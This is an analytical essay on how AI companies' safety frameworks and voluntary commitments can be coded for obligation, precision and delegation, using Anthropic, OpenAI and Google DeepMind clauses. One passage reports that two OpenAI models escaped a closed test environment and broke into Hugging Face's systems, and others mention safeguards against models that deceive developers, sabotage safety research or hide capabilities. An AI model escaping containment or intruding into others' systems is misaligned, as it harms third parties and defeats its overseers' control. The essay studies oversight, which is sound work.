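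Wang and colleagues did not test whether companies kept the more specific pledges more often, and their scores show no clear pattern. The pledges to limit access to weights and to reward people for finding flaws are fairly specific, and both scored poorly. The pledge to research societal risks is one of the vaguest, and it scored slightly above average.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, so the scores don't show that vague pledges work better. Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private, and public reporting was the only commitment in which they had promised to publish what they did. Low scores for weight security may therefore be due to secrecy as much as neglect.

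The scores for vague pledges also depend heavily on how Wang and colleagues filled in the missing detail. One sentence commits companies to both "empowering trust and safety teams" and "advancing AI safety research", which are about equally vague. Only two companies got the point for empowering teams, while twelve got it for safety research. To give the point for empowering teams, the researchers required a named team with adequate resources or authority to deal with risks. If they had accepted any named team, the score would probably have been much higher without any change in what companies did.

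They were more lenient on child protection, giving credit for constructive steps even if a company also did things that worked against the pledge. Meta received the point for working with child-protection organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents some abuse from being detected.

The order in which companies signed also suggests a selection problem. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply before scoring ended, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. The rubric has no baseline from before the companies signed, so it can't show how much any of them changed.

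The commitments may not have applied to some companies. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the September text covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Under a strict reading, a company that never built such a model could not have broken them. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, which is a sensible way to compare practices but does not quite measure compliance.

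They recommend that future commitments state precise goals and what evidence would show that a company had met them. Their difficulty scoring the text is good evidence that precise pledges would be easier to check. To find out whether companies would also keep them more often, researchers would have to code each pledge's precision without knowing how companies had scored on it, and compare what the companies did before and after signing.

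## How frontier AI safety frameworks have been coded

Researchers can score a company's safety framework on which precautions it covers or on how firmly the company has promised to take them. Treaty coders keep these two measures separate. Researchers who have scored AI frameworks had the more practical aim of finding out whether outsiders can rely on these documents, and they often combined both measures in a single code.

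### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that signatories of the Seoul commitments had published. Its 65 criteria, each with a checklist, come from a risk management scheme that adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. On risk tolerance, for instance, a company has to state the maximum risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths from biological weapons or an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks.

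Each company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0, one that covers it moderately well but leaves important gaps gets 50, and one that covers it in an exemplary way gets 100. A company that writes that it "may consider" a measure scores lower than one that writes that it "will" take the measure. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave the four groups in the table equal weight.

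| Group | Examples of what the criteria cover | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known and unknown risks, and scenarios for how harm could happen | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk tolerance, capability thresholds, a policy for pausing | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse, continued monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Risk officers, audits, board oversight, protection for staff who raise concerns | 20% | 75% |
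| Overall | | 18% | 51% |

Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI one point behind. The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion. If one company scores 90 on audits and 10 on security, and another scores the reverse, each averages 50 but the ceiling is 90. Stelling and colleagues argue from this ceiling that much better frameworks are feasible, because some company has already written each part. However, 24 of the 65 top scores belong to companies outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues concede that those companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

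The 28 percent ceiling for risk analysis looks too low. It equals OpenAI's own score in that group, but OpenAI scored only 10 percent on one of the group's criteria, how well a company must secure its models at each level of capability. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent on it. A framework that combined OpenAI's provisions with G42's on that criterion should score above 28 percent. The overall ceiling of 51 percent is the average of the four group ceilings, so it is probably too low as well.

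One researcher scored three of the groups and a second scored governance, then two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. Nobody independently scored the frameworks a second time, so the study has no figure for intercoder agreement. It also reports G42's governance score as 38 percent in the tables and 42 percent in the discussion, so small gaps between companies mean little. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues work, helped to write G42's framework, which came third. They disclose this, and they give a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores so that readers can check them.

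Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored documents, not conduct. A careful company that publishes little will therefore score badly, while one that makes detailed promises will score well even if it breaks them, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the evaluation report it had promised in its framework. They also gave credit for having a process regardless of its quality, so a company can score well for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that no dangerous model ever reaches it.

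### One score for wording and content

OpenAI and xAI both scored 50 percent on whether they would stop if they could not control a risk. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities, but its promise did not cover withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risk was "material and unjustifiable". A treaty coder would score the two very differently on obligation, because OpenAI accepted a duty while xAI reserved a right it already had.

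Google DeepMind scored 75 percent, the highest of the twelve companies, on whether a company keeps checking that its safeguards still work. The score is based on a passage saying that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". This addresses the subject explicitly but commits the company to very little.

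The other scores reflect how much detail a company gives, or what institutions it has set up, more than how firmly it commits itself. Amazon scored highest on security, at 74 percent, largely because it describes its infrastructure over nearly three pages and names the encryption standards it uses. The score for having an executive in charge of risk depends on whether a company has created the post, and the median is 0.

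Wording affects the results somewhat. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, whereas another ranking, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Google DeepMind's heavier use of discretionary phrases and partly to Meta's more explicit promises on modelling and monitoring risks. But readers can't tell from Anthropic's total of 34 percent whether it promised more than its rivals or promised it more firmly. Another team could find out with fairly little work by coding the verbs in the 780 published quotations separately from the detail.

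The top-scoring text is also no longer current. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, after their assessment had closed.

### Does OpenAI's framework demand anything?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) coded a single document, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. Its codes come from affordance theory, which studies how objects make actions easier or harder for particular people. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, and a locked gate prevents it. The paper coded how the framework's text makes actions easier or harder for three actors: OpenAI's chief executive, an internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, and a safety committee of the board.

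| Code | Strength | Example from the OpenAI framework |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | The actor has no way around it | None |
| Requests | The actor can decline | Evaluating whether models could help with cyberattacks |
| Encourages | Makes an action more likely | Releasing models with "Medium" capability for severe harm |
| Allows | Neutral | The chief executive's rejecting the advisers' recommendations |
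| Discourages | Makes an action less likely | The advisers' asking for extra safeguards on "Medium" models |
| Refuses | The actor has no way around it | The advisers' blocking a decision by the chief executive |

Coggins and colleagues also compared the framework with a published list of 24 categories of AI risk. They coded it as "requests" for some evaluation in three categories and for some research in three more, and as "allows" for evaluation in the other 18. They never coded it as "demands", and they conclude that it guarantees no safety practice.

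Part of Coggins and colleagues' reasoning is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". But the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations and every contract are also only documents. By this reasoning no text could ever be coded "demands", so the code could not distinguish a strong framework from a weak one. Coggins and colleagues also apply the argument inconsistently. They define "refuses" as equal in strength to "demands", and they use it for the clause that stops the advisers from holding up the chief executive, even though their argument implies that a PDF cannot restrain the advisers either.

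The rest of the reasoning, about who makes the final decision, is better. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the advisory group, sets its resources, may reject its recommendations and may decide without it. The board "may reverse a decision", but Coggins and colleagues doubt that it would, because it tried to hold the chief executive to account in 2023 and failed. They add that the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee, although their source is the 2024 announcement of the committee's founding.

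Suppose OpenAI removed the chief executive's power to overrule the advisers and required the board's consent before it released any model with critical capabilities. The document would still be a PDF, so the first argument would still support the same coding, but the second would be much weaker. In treaty coders' terms, the framework as written contains some firm obligations but delegates almost nothing to anyone outside the company. "Demands nothing" combines these two facts in one code and makes the wording sound weaker than it is.

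The "encourages" code is also doubtful. OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" from its framework, explaining that it had not used them in its operations. Coggins and colleagues read this as encouragement to release models of medium capability. The neutral code, "allows", seems to fit better, since the change leaves such models outside the scheme.

### Competitor clauses as escape clauses

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a framework in October 2025 compared their own risks, openly or by implication, with those of competitors' models. The reasoning is that if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a developer that keeps strict safeguards may do little to make the world safer and may lose business.

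Treaty coders would record these provisions as two different kinds. Meta's is a contingent duty, because its thresholds apply only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model could do the same, the duty never arises. Microsoft and Amazon similarly measure what a model adds to tools that people can already get. OpenAI and, until 2026, Anthropic had something closer to a true escape clause.

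| | What triggers the clause | Who decides | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a model with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards | OpenAI, which must "rigorously confirm" it | Judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim |
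| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Press for regulation in the United States |
| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind, by implication | Nothing specified |

All three are self-judging, like the withdrawal clause in arms control treaties. OpenAI's is the most tightly drafted, since a critic could at least check whether the company had made a public acknowledgement. But OpenAI need not give advance notice, and it judges for itself whether it meets the most important condition, that overall risk should not rise.

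Williams and colleagues explain why that assessment is difficult. The company has to work out how capable the rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and how relaxing its own safeguards would change the total risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it could not say for certain whether the model had crossed a threshold. Judging a competitor's model from outside is harder, especially because companies keep some safeguards confidential.

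Staying "more protective" than a rival does not keep the total number of failures down either. Suppose a rival with 1 million users has safeguards that fail 4 times a year per million users, while a company with 100 million users has safeguards that fail once a year per million. If the larger company relaxes its safeguards until they fail 3 times per million, it is still more protective than the rival, but total failures rise from 104 to 304 a year. OpenAI's clause would forbid this if OpenAI calculated the total correctly. Williams and colleagues also worry that one careless developer could cause several others to lower their safeguards at once, or that small relaxations could accumulate without anyone noticing.

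Whether coders find an escape clause tied to competitors depends on how the codebook defines one. Williams and colleagues date Google DeepMind's first such clause to version 2.0, in February 2025, which made the company's adoption of its protocols depend partly on what others did. Stelling and colleagues report that version 2.0 had no such clause and that version 3.0 introduced it in September, when Google DeepMind allowed release decisions to consider how a model's risk compared with that of competitors' models. Williams and colleagues counted any dependence on competitors, while Stelling and colleagues looked for an explicit comparison of risk. Coders would have to choose one definition before they could say whether the revision added an escape clause or removed one.

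### Three rewritten promises

A coder can track how a framework changes by comparing the wording of one promise across successive versions. The table does this for one promise from each of three companies.

| Company and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on training and releasing dangerous models | Version 2.2, May 2025: "a public commitment not to train or deploy" them without adequate safeguards | Version 3.4, July 2026: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry |
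| OpenAI, on finding new kinds of risk | First version, December 2023: a "dedicated workstream" for identifying and adding them | Version 2, April 2025: no commitment to a process for discovering them |
| Google DeepMind, on its safety cases | Version 2.0, February 2025: "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revised threat models | Version 3.0, September 2025: "may be updated if deemed necessary" |

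Google DeepMind's change is the easiest to code. The company replaced "will" with "may" and added a condition that it judges for itself, so obligation fell. OpenAI's change is an omission, so a coder who reads only the current text would miss it. Stelling and colleagues caught it because one of their criteria covers unknown risks. No company scored above 10 percent on that criterion.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) differ in structure as well as in wording. In the later policy, the company separates what it plans to do from what it thinks all developers ought to do. It keeps a duty to delay development or release in only two situations, both of which concern its competitors and its most capable models:

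- If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until it matches their overall record on reducing risk.

Under version 2.2, the duty stayed in place if Anthropic did not know what its rivals were doing, but under version 3.4 it does not begin unless Anthropic knows. The company expects to lack this information in many cases. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which a coder would have to treat as hortatory at best.

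Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The old promise may have had another problem. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" it created to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Still, a company that judges for itself when a firm duty applies can relieve the pressure by deciding that the duty does not apply yet, and coding the verb will not show this.

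Other parts of the new policy are firmer or more exact than before. Anthropic will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and the policy defines the threshold for automated AI research in far more detail. One way to reach the threshold is for AI progress to run at double its normal rate, provided that automated research plausibly caused much of the increase. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, which is an 81-fold gain because yearly gains multiply (9 × 9).

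Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. According to Anthropic, readers had pointed out that the first wording could refer either to the speed of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers, and in version 3.1 the company specified that it meant the speed of AI progress. In version 3.4 it clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research but everything else slowed down, leaving overall progress steady. The definition has therefore become more precise, although the promise to pause has become less binding.

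Google DeepMind's revisions have also weakened its framework in some places and strengthened it in others. In September 2025 it replaced one threshold, "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", with acceleration from "historical rates", which is less precise. But version 3.1, published in April 2026, adds an earlier capability level at which the company begins assessing and limiting a risk, and raises the security standard for misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

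Outsiders can judge such changes more fairly when a company explains them. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic, which published extensive reasons for version 3, with Google DeepMind and xAI, which weakened some commitments without clear justification. For example, xAI changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "we may notify".

### The dispute over an "ambiguous" safeguard

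In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of leaving out some of those safeguards, specifically the ones meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

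OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant. OpenAI said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, but that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute measures.

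The two readings differ only for a model that is dangerous in cybersecurity but not autonomous, which is how OpenAI described this one. Each reading is fairly clear on its own, so the dispute was over which condition applied, not over a vague word such as "appropriate". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

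OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided whether it had complied. Gallagher, presenting the Midas Project's case, points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model is released. California's attorney general could pursue a violation afterwards, but the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A coder can therefore record that the passage is disputed, but no ruling has settled what it means.

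A second dispute followed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The dispute was over whether the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI must halt development. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought they had. But part of the definition refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading favoured the critics, but allowed that this phrase might require a more severe kind of flaw than the models had used. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold and promised a technical report.

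The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could not easily reuse its February defence for them. Two weeks later, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, another model then in development. "Cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than "has reached", and a precise threshold would specify which of the two triggers the duty to halt.

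OpenAI must halt only until it has "specified" the safeguards that a critical model would need. A coder who recorded "halt" as an unconditional duty would miss that the company can end the halt by writing its own standard.

### The same words under a new law

California's SB 53 changed the legal force of framework promises in January 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer now risks a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. The statute also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. A sentence such as "we will test every model before release" could therefore change from a voluntary promise to a legal duty without any change in its wording. This somewhat weakens the argument, which Coggins and colleagues made in 2025, that a framework is only a PDF.

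The fine is too small to give companies much reason to worry about a single breach. Gallagher cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, and at that rate the company takes in the $1 million fine in about 26 minutes. Treaty coders don't consider the size of a penalty when they code obligation, but anyone who wants to predict conduct would need to record it.

A coder also has to find out which document the law applies to. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls that document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Stelling and colleagues scored the policy instead because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic says the policy remains voluntary. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" differently from SB 53, which defines it by incidents that cause more than 50 deaths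 or $1 billion in property damage. The policy uses the phrase for dangers such as threats to human existence and leaves the statutory meaning to Anthropic's compliance documents.

OpenAI later made a similar division. In February, the Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework was binding under SB 53. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the law in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The case that some promises in the Preparedness Framework were legally binding may therefore have been stronger in February than in June.

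The European Union's rules add an outside authority. A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. This raises obligation. It also raises delegation, because the AI Office now has a standard for judging the company's framework. The code may limit the use of competitor clauses. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing a company to compare itself with openly available models when it decides how well to secure its own, but find it unclear whether the company may do the same for safeguards against harmful use.

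Outside reviewers can raise delegation without new law. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that matters to the assessment. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside its board, has also had the power to request a review, and it must approve the reviewer. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

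Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their findings within 30 days. They may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's size, cost or architecture, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' earlier frameworks and gave all of them 0 percent on whether the company promises not to interfere with outside findings. Anthropic's new policy would probably score higher than its old one on this criterion.

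These reviews are a form of monitoring with public reports, and the reviewers have far less authority than a court. They can publicly disagree with Anthropic's assessment and recommend further precautions, but the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy still decide whether the company goes ahead. The board and the trust must also approve the risk report when the case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose.

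## Treaty coding and finance metrics applied to the same AI commitments

AI companies revise their safety frameworks often, so human scores can go out of date within months. Finance and accounting researchers face this problem on a larger scale, because thousands of listed companies file long reports every year. These researchers rely on automatic text metrics, which anyone could also run on the AI frameworks.

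### Five finance metrics

- **Readability** is often measured with the Fog index, which is 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables). The result approximates the years of schooling a reader needs. Finance researchers use it to detect reports that are hard to follow, perhaps because managers want to obscure bad results.
- **Year-on-year similarity** compares how often each word occurs in two versions of a document. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the counts of word *i*, the cosine similarity is Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ*aᵢ*² × Σ*bᵢ*²). Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. A low score shows that a company has rewritten text it usually copies from the previous year.
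- **Boilerplate share** is the number of words in sentences that contain a stock phrase, divided by all words. A stock phrase might be any four words in a row that most other companies also use. The metric detects generic text.
- **Specificity** is the number of names, numbers and dates divided by all words. It helps to show whether a company is describing its own risks or risks that any company could face.
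- **Hedging share** is the number of hedging words divided by all words. It detects uncertainty about the business. The widely used list of weak modal words by Loughran and McDonald includes "may", "might", "could" and "suggests".

Company filings mostly describe past results and possible future ones, but a framework also contains promises, which none of the five metrics was designed to identify.

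### One changed verb

If a company changes "will" to "may" in the commitment "We will pause deployment if the model crosses the threshold", it no longer has a duty to pause. It can choose whether to pause, as it could have without any written commitment.

| Measure | "Will" | "May" |
|---|---|---|
| Fog index | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Cosine similarity to the "will" version | 1 | 0.92 |
| Boilerplate share | Depends on other companies' wording | Depends on other companies' wording |
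| Specificity | 0 | 0 |
| Hedging share | 0 | 10% |
| DIMI | 0 | 0 |
| Obligation | Duty, once the model crosses the threshold | No duty |
| Precision | Depends on how the company defines "the threshold" | The same |
| Delegation | None | None |

The Fog index stays the same because both versions have ten words, and only "deployment" has three syllables. For the cosine similarity, "the" occurs twice in each version and eight other words occur once, so the squared word counts sum to 4 + 8 = 12. The versions share "the" and seven of the other words, so the numerator is 4 + 7 = 11 and the similarity is 11/12. If the software first discards common words, including the two verbs that differ, the similarity is 1.

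If "we will pause deployment" were the only stock phrase in the sentence, changing the verb would lower the boilerplate share from 100 percent to zero. If the stock phrase were "if the model crosses" instead, both versions would score 100 percent. DIMI, the share of sentences containing a word from a list of vague adjectives, is zero for both versions because neither verb is on the list.

The hedging share is the only finance metric that points in the right direction, but it can't distinguish a weak promise from a cautious statement of fact. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains one of its thresholds with the sentence "This milestone suggests AI self-improvement may be beginning to accelerate", which doesn't promise anything. Two of the sentence's ten words are on the hedging list, so it scores 20 percent, twice as much as the sentence that withdrew a duty.

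Cosine similarity can also be low after a harmless edit. "The company will halt release whenever a system exceeds its limit" imposes nearly the same duty as the original sentence but shares only "the" and "will" with it, so the similarity is 3 / √(12 × 11), or 0.26. Someone looking only for low scores would investigate this paraphrase and miss the change from "will" to "may". Changing only that verb in a framework of several thousand words would leave the similarity above 0.999, so analysts should compare matching sentences as well as whole documents.

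### Six clauses from Anthropic and OpenAI

Real clauses are harder to code than the invented sentence. The six below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which was still current on 2 December 2026, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

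The codes use three levels:

| Level | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | A duty with no condition, or one that outsiders can check | The text settles what the company must do and when | An outsider can make a binding decision |
| Medium | A duty whose condition the company judges | The text settles what the company must do, but not when the duty starts or ends | An outsider can examine the company's conduct and publish findings |
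| Low | An effort, a permission or a description of current practice | The text leaves both open | The company decides alone |

The next table gives the codes and the finance scores for each clause. Two codes in a cell mean that fair coders could differ.

| Clause | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Fog index | Specificity | Core DIMI word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months | High | High | Low or medium | 3.6 | 11% | None |
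| 2. Anthropic delays development if it has a clear lead | Medium | Low or medium | Low | 14.6 | 0 | None |
| 3. Anthropic makes a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard | Low | Low | Low | 11.4 | 0 | None |
| 4. Anthropic obtains an outside review of some redacted reports | Medium or high | Medium | Medium | 21.8 | 3% | None |
| 5. OpenAI does not release "High" models until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Low or medium | Medium | Low | 16.0 | 0 | None |
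| 6. OpenAI halts development of "Critical" models until it has specified safeguards | Low or medium | Medium | Low | 16.2 | 0 | "Critical" |

The finance scores come from the main sentence of each clause. The last column uses only DIMI's seven core words, so the full list of 54 might flag more. None of the six sentences contains a word from the weak-modal list, so every clause has a hedging share of zero.

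**Clause 1** is easy to code for obligation and precision, because Anthropic writes that it "will publish" the reports and readers can check whether one is late. Delegation is less clear. Under a different section of the policy, the company commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. A coder would rate delegation low based on the clause alone, but could rate it medium based on the whole policy.

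**Clause 2** is Anthropic's duty to delay when it has, or will "imminently" have, a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its competitors. The duty ends when the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead". "Delay" describes an action, which supports a medium code for precision, but the company decides when the delay starts and ends, which supports a low one.

Recent events show how much the definition of the trigger matters. A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, found that this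 model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain.

Both findings can be true because Anthropic can meet the threshold through the pace of progress across its models, while the delay duty depends on a particular model being highly capable. One coder could conclude that the first condition now holds, since Anthropic expects future models to continue the trend. Another could reply that the company has not identified any model that meets it. The policy has no rule for deciding when a finding about pace also counts as a finding about a particular model.

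**Clause 3** shows why coders can't judge obligation from the word "will" alone. Anthropic "will make a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is much better than its own and Anthropic could match it at comparable or lower cost. The company adds that it will not necessarily delay development to do this. The verb is as firm as in clause 1, but the promise is only to try. A coder using the scale of Abbott and colleagues would call this a hortatory duty.

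**Clause 4** applies only to risk reports that cover a highly capable model and have significant redactions. Redactions are significant if they leave out information "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important". The chief executive, the official responsible for the policy, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can judge whether redactions meet this standard. A coder could rate obligation as high because management can't prevent the board or the trust from finding the redactions significant. But the company itself decides whether a model is highly capable, so medium is also defensible.

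**Clause 5** has no "will" or "shall". OpenAI writes "We do not deploy" such models until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. This could describe a current practice that OpenAI is free to change. But a similar sentence on the framework's first page, "We won't deploy these very capable models", is clearly a promise. A coder who reads both sentences would probably choose medium, while one who codes each sentence separately might choose low.

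**Clause 6**, an instruction to "halt further development", seems firm, but it appears in a table column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and a coder could reasonably treat a guideline as a recommendation. The clause also doesn't specify whether OpenAI must stop work on only one model or on others too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds.

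OpenAI has since had to apply this clause. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company paused "certain frontier training" after finding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. The clause gives no test for whether pausing certain training counts as halting "further development", which depends on what else continued.

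### What the scores miss

The finance metrics agree with the human codes in one respect. Clause 1 has both the highest precision code and the highest specificity score of the six clauses, because its deadline is a number. Six clauses are too few to test the metric, so this comparison is only an illustration.

The Fog index is barely related to any of the codes. Clause 4 scores as the hardest to read, at 21.8, yet it is the only one that clearly gives an outsider a role. It is long because it specifies which reports need a review. The index is also unreliable for short passages. If the software counts three syllables in "every" instead of two, the score for clause 1 rises from 3.6 to 8.0.

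DIMI flags only clause 6, because it contains the word "Critical", and this is a poor reason. "Critical" is on DIMI's core list because negotiators use it loosely, but OpenAI's framework defines it as a level, with a paragraph of criteria for each type of risk. Each sentence that mentions the Critical threshold would therefore make the framework look vaguer. The most open-ended word in clause 5 is "sufficiently", which isn't on the core list. The full list includes "sufficient", but a search for exact words would miss "sufficiently".

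A promise can become more specific while getting weaker. Anthropic used to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised to share them with at least 200 employees. It explained that some information is too sensitive to circulate widely as the company grows. The new promise includes a number but lets the company show the full report to fewer people.

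Codes for obligation and precision would also miss this change, because both versions are firm and reasonably exact. A researcher would need a separate code for how demanding a promise is, like the one treaty researchers use.

A numerical threshold can also leave room for disagreement. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of AI progress is double the normal rate. In August, the company reported that its leading indicators showed acceleration below a factor of 2. Zinner notes that METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though METR agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough for the difference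 between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, so a coder who scored the threshold as precise just because it contains a number would overstate its precision.

### When each approach is worth using

Treaty coding suits the parts of a framework that matter most to outsiders: what the company must do, what triggers the duty and who decides. It is slow, but there are few frameworks to code. If twelve frameworks had 100 clauses each and a coder spent three minutes on each clause, coding them all once would take 60 hours. At the same rate, 7,000 annual reports of the same length would take 35,000 hours, which is why finance researchers automate the work.

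The finance metrics are also less reliable with so few frameworks. A noisy score can still show a pattern across thousands of filings because many errors cancel out, but with only twelve frameworks, one misread heading or defined term can change a company's rank.

Finance metrics are better than treaty coding for tracking revisions. Software can compare each sentence with its closest match in the previous version and list those that changed. If a tenth of the 1,200 clauses had changed, a coder would have 120 to reread, or about six hours of work. Everyone who runs the same software on the same files will get the same list. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, so the software would help more with companies that don't. The list doesn't show whether a revision strengthened or weakened a promise, so a person still needs to code the changed sentences.

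The metrics can also find copied text. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. A search for shared phrases could show whether such borrowing extends to the wording, and help researchers trace how a strong clause or a loophole spreads. It would miss ideas that a company had borrowed but put in its own words. The usual definition of boilerplate also needs adjusting, since each framework makes up 8 percent of a sample of twelve. Recording which companies share a phrase would be more useful than asking whether most of them do.

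### Promises without a counterparty

An important mismatch between treaty coding and company frameworks is that nobody outside the company is a party to a framework. Outsiders therefore lack the rights of a treaty partner, who would have a legal claim if the company broke a promise and a say if it rewrote one.

The first version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months, and the company finished one set three days late. It disclosed this itself, said the delay had improved the tests, and extended the interval to six months in the next version. The original deadline was precise enough that anyone with the dates could identify the breach. The change may have been justified, since rushed tests can miss dangerous capabilities, but under a treaty the company would have had to persuade the other parties to accept it.

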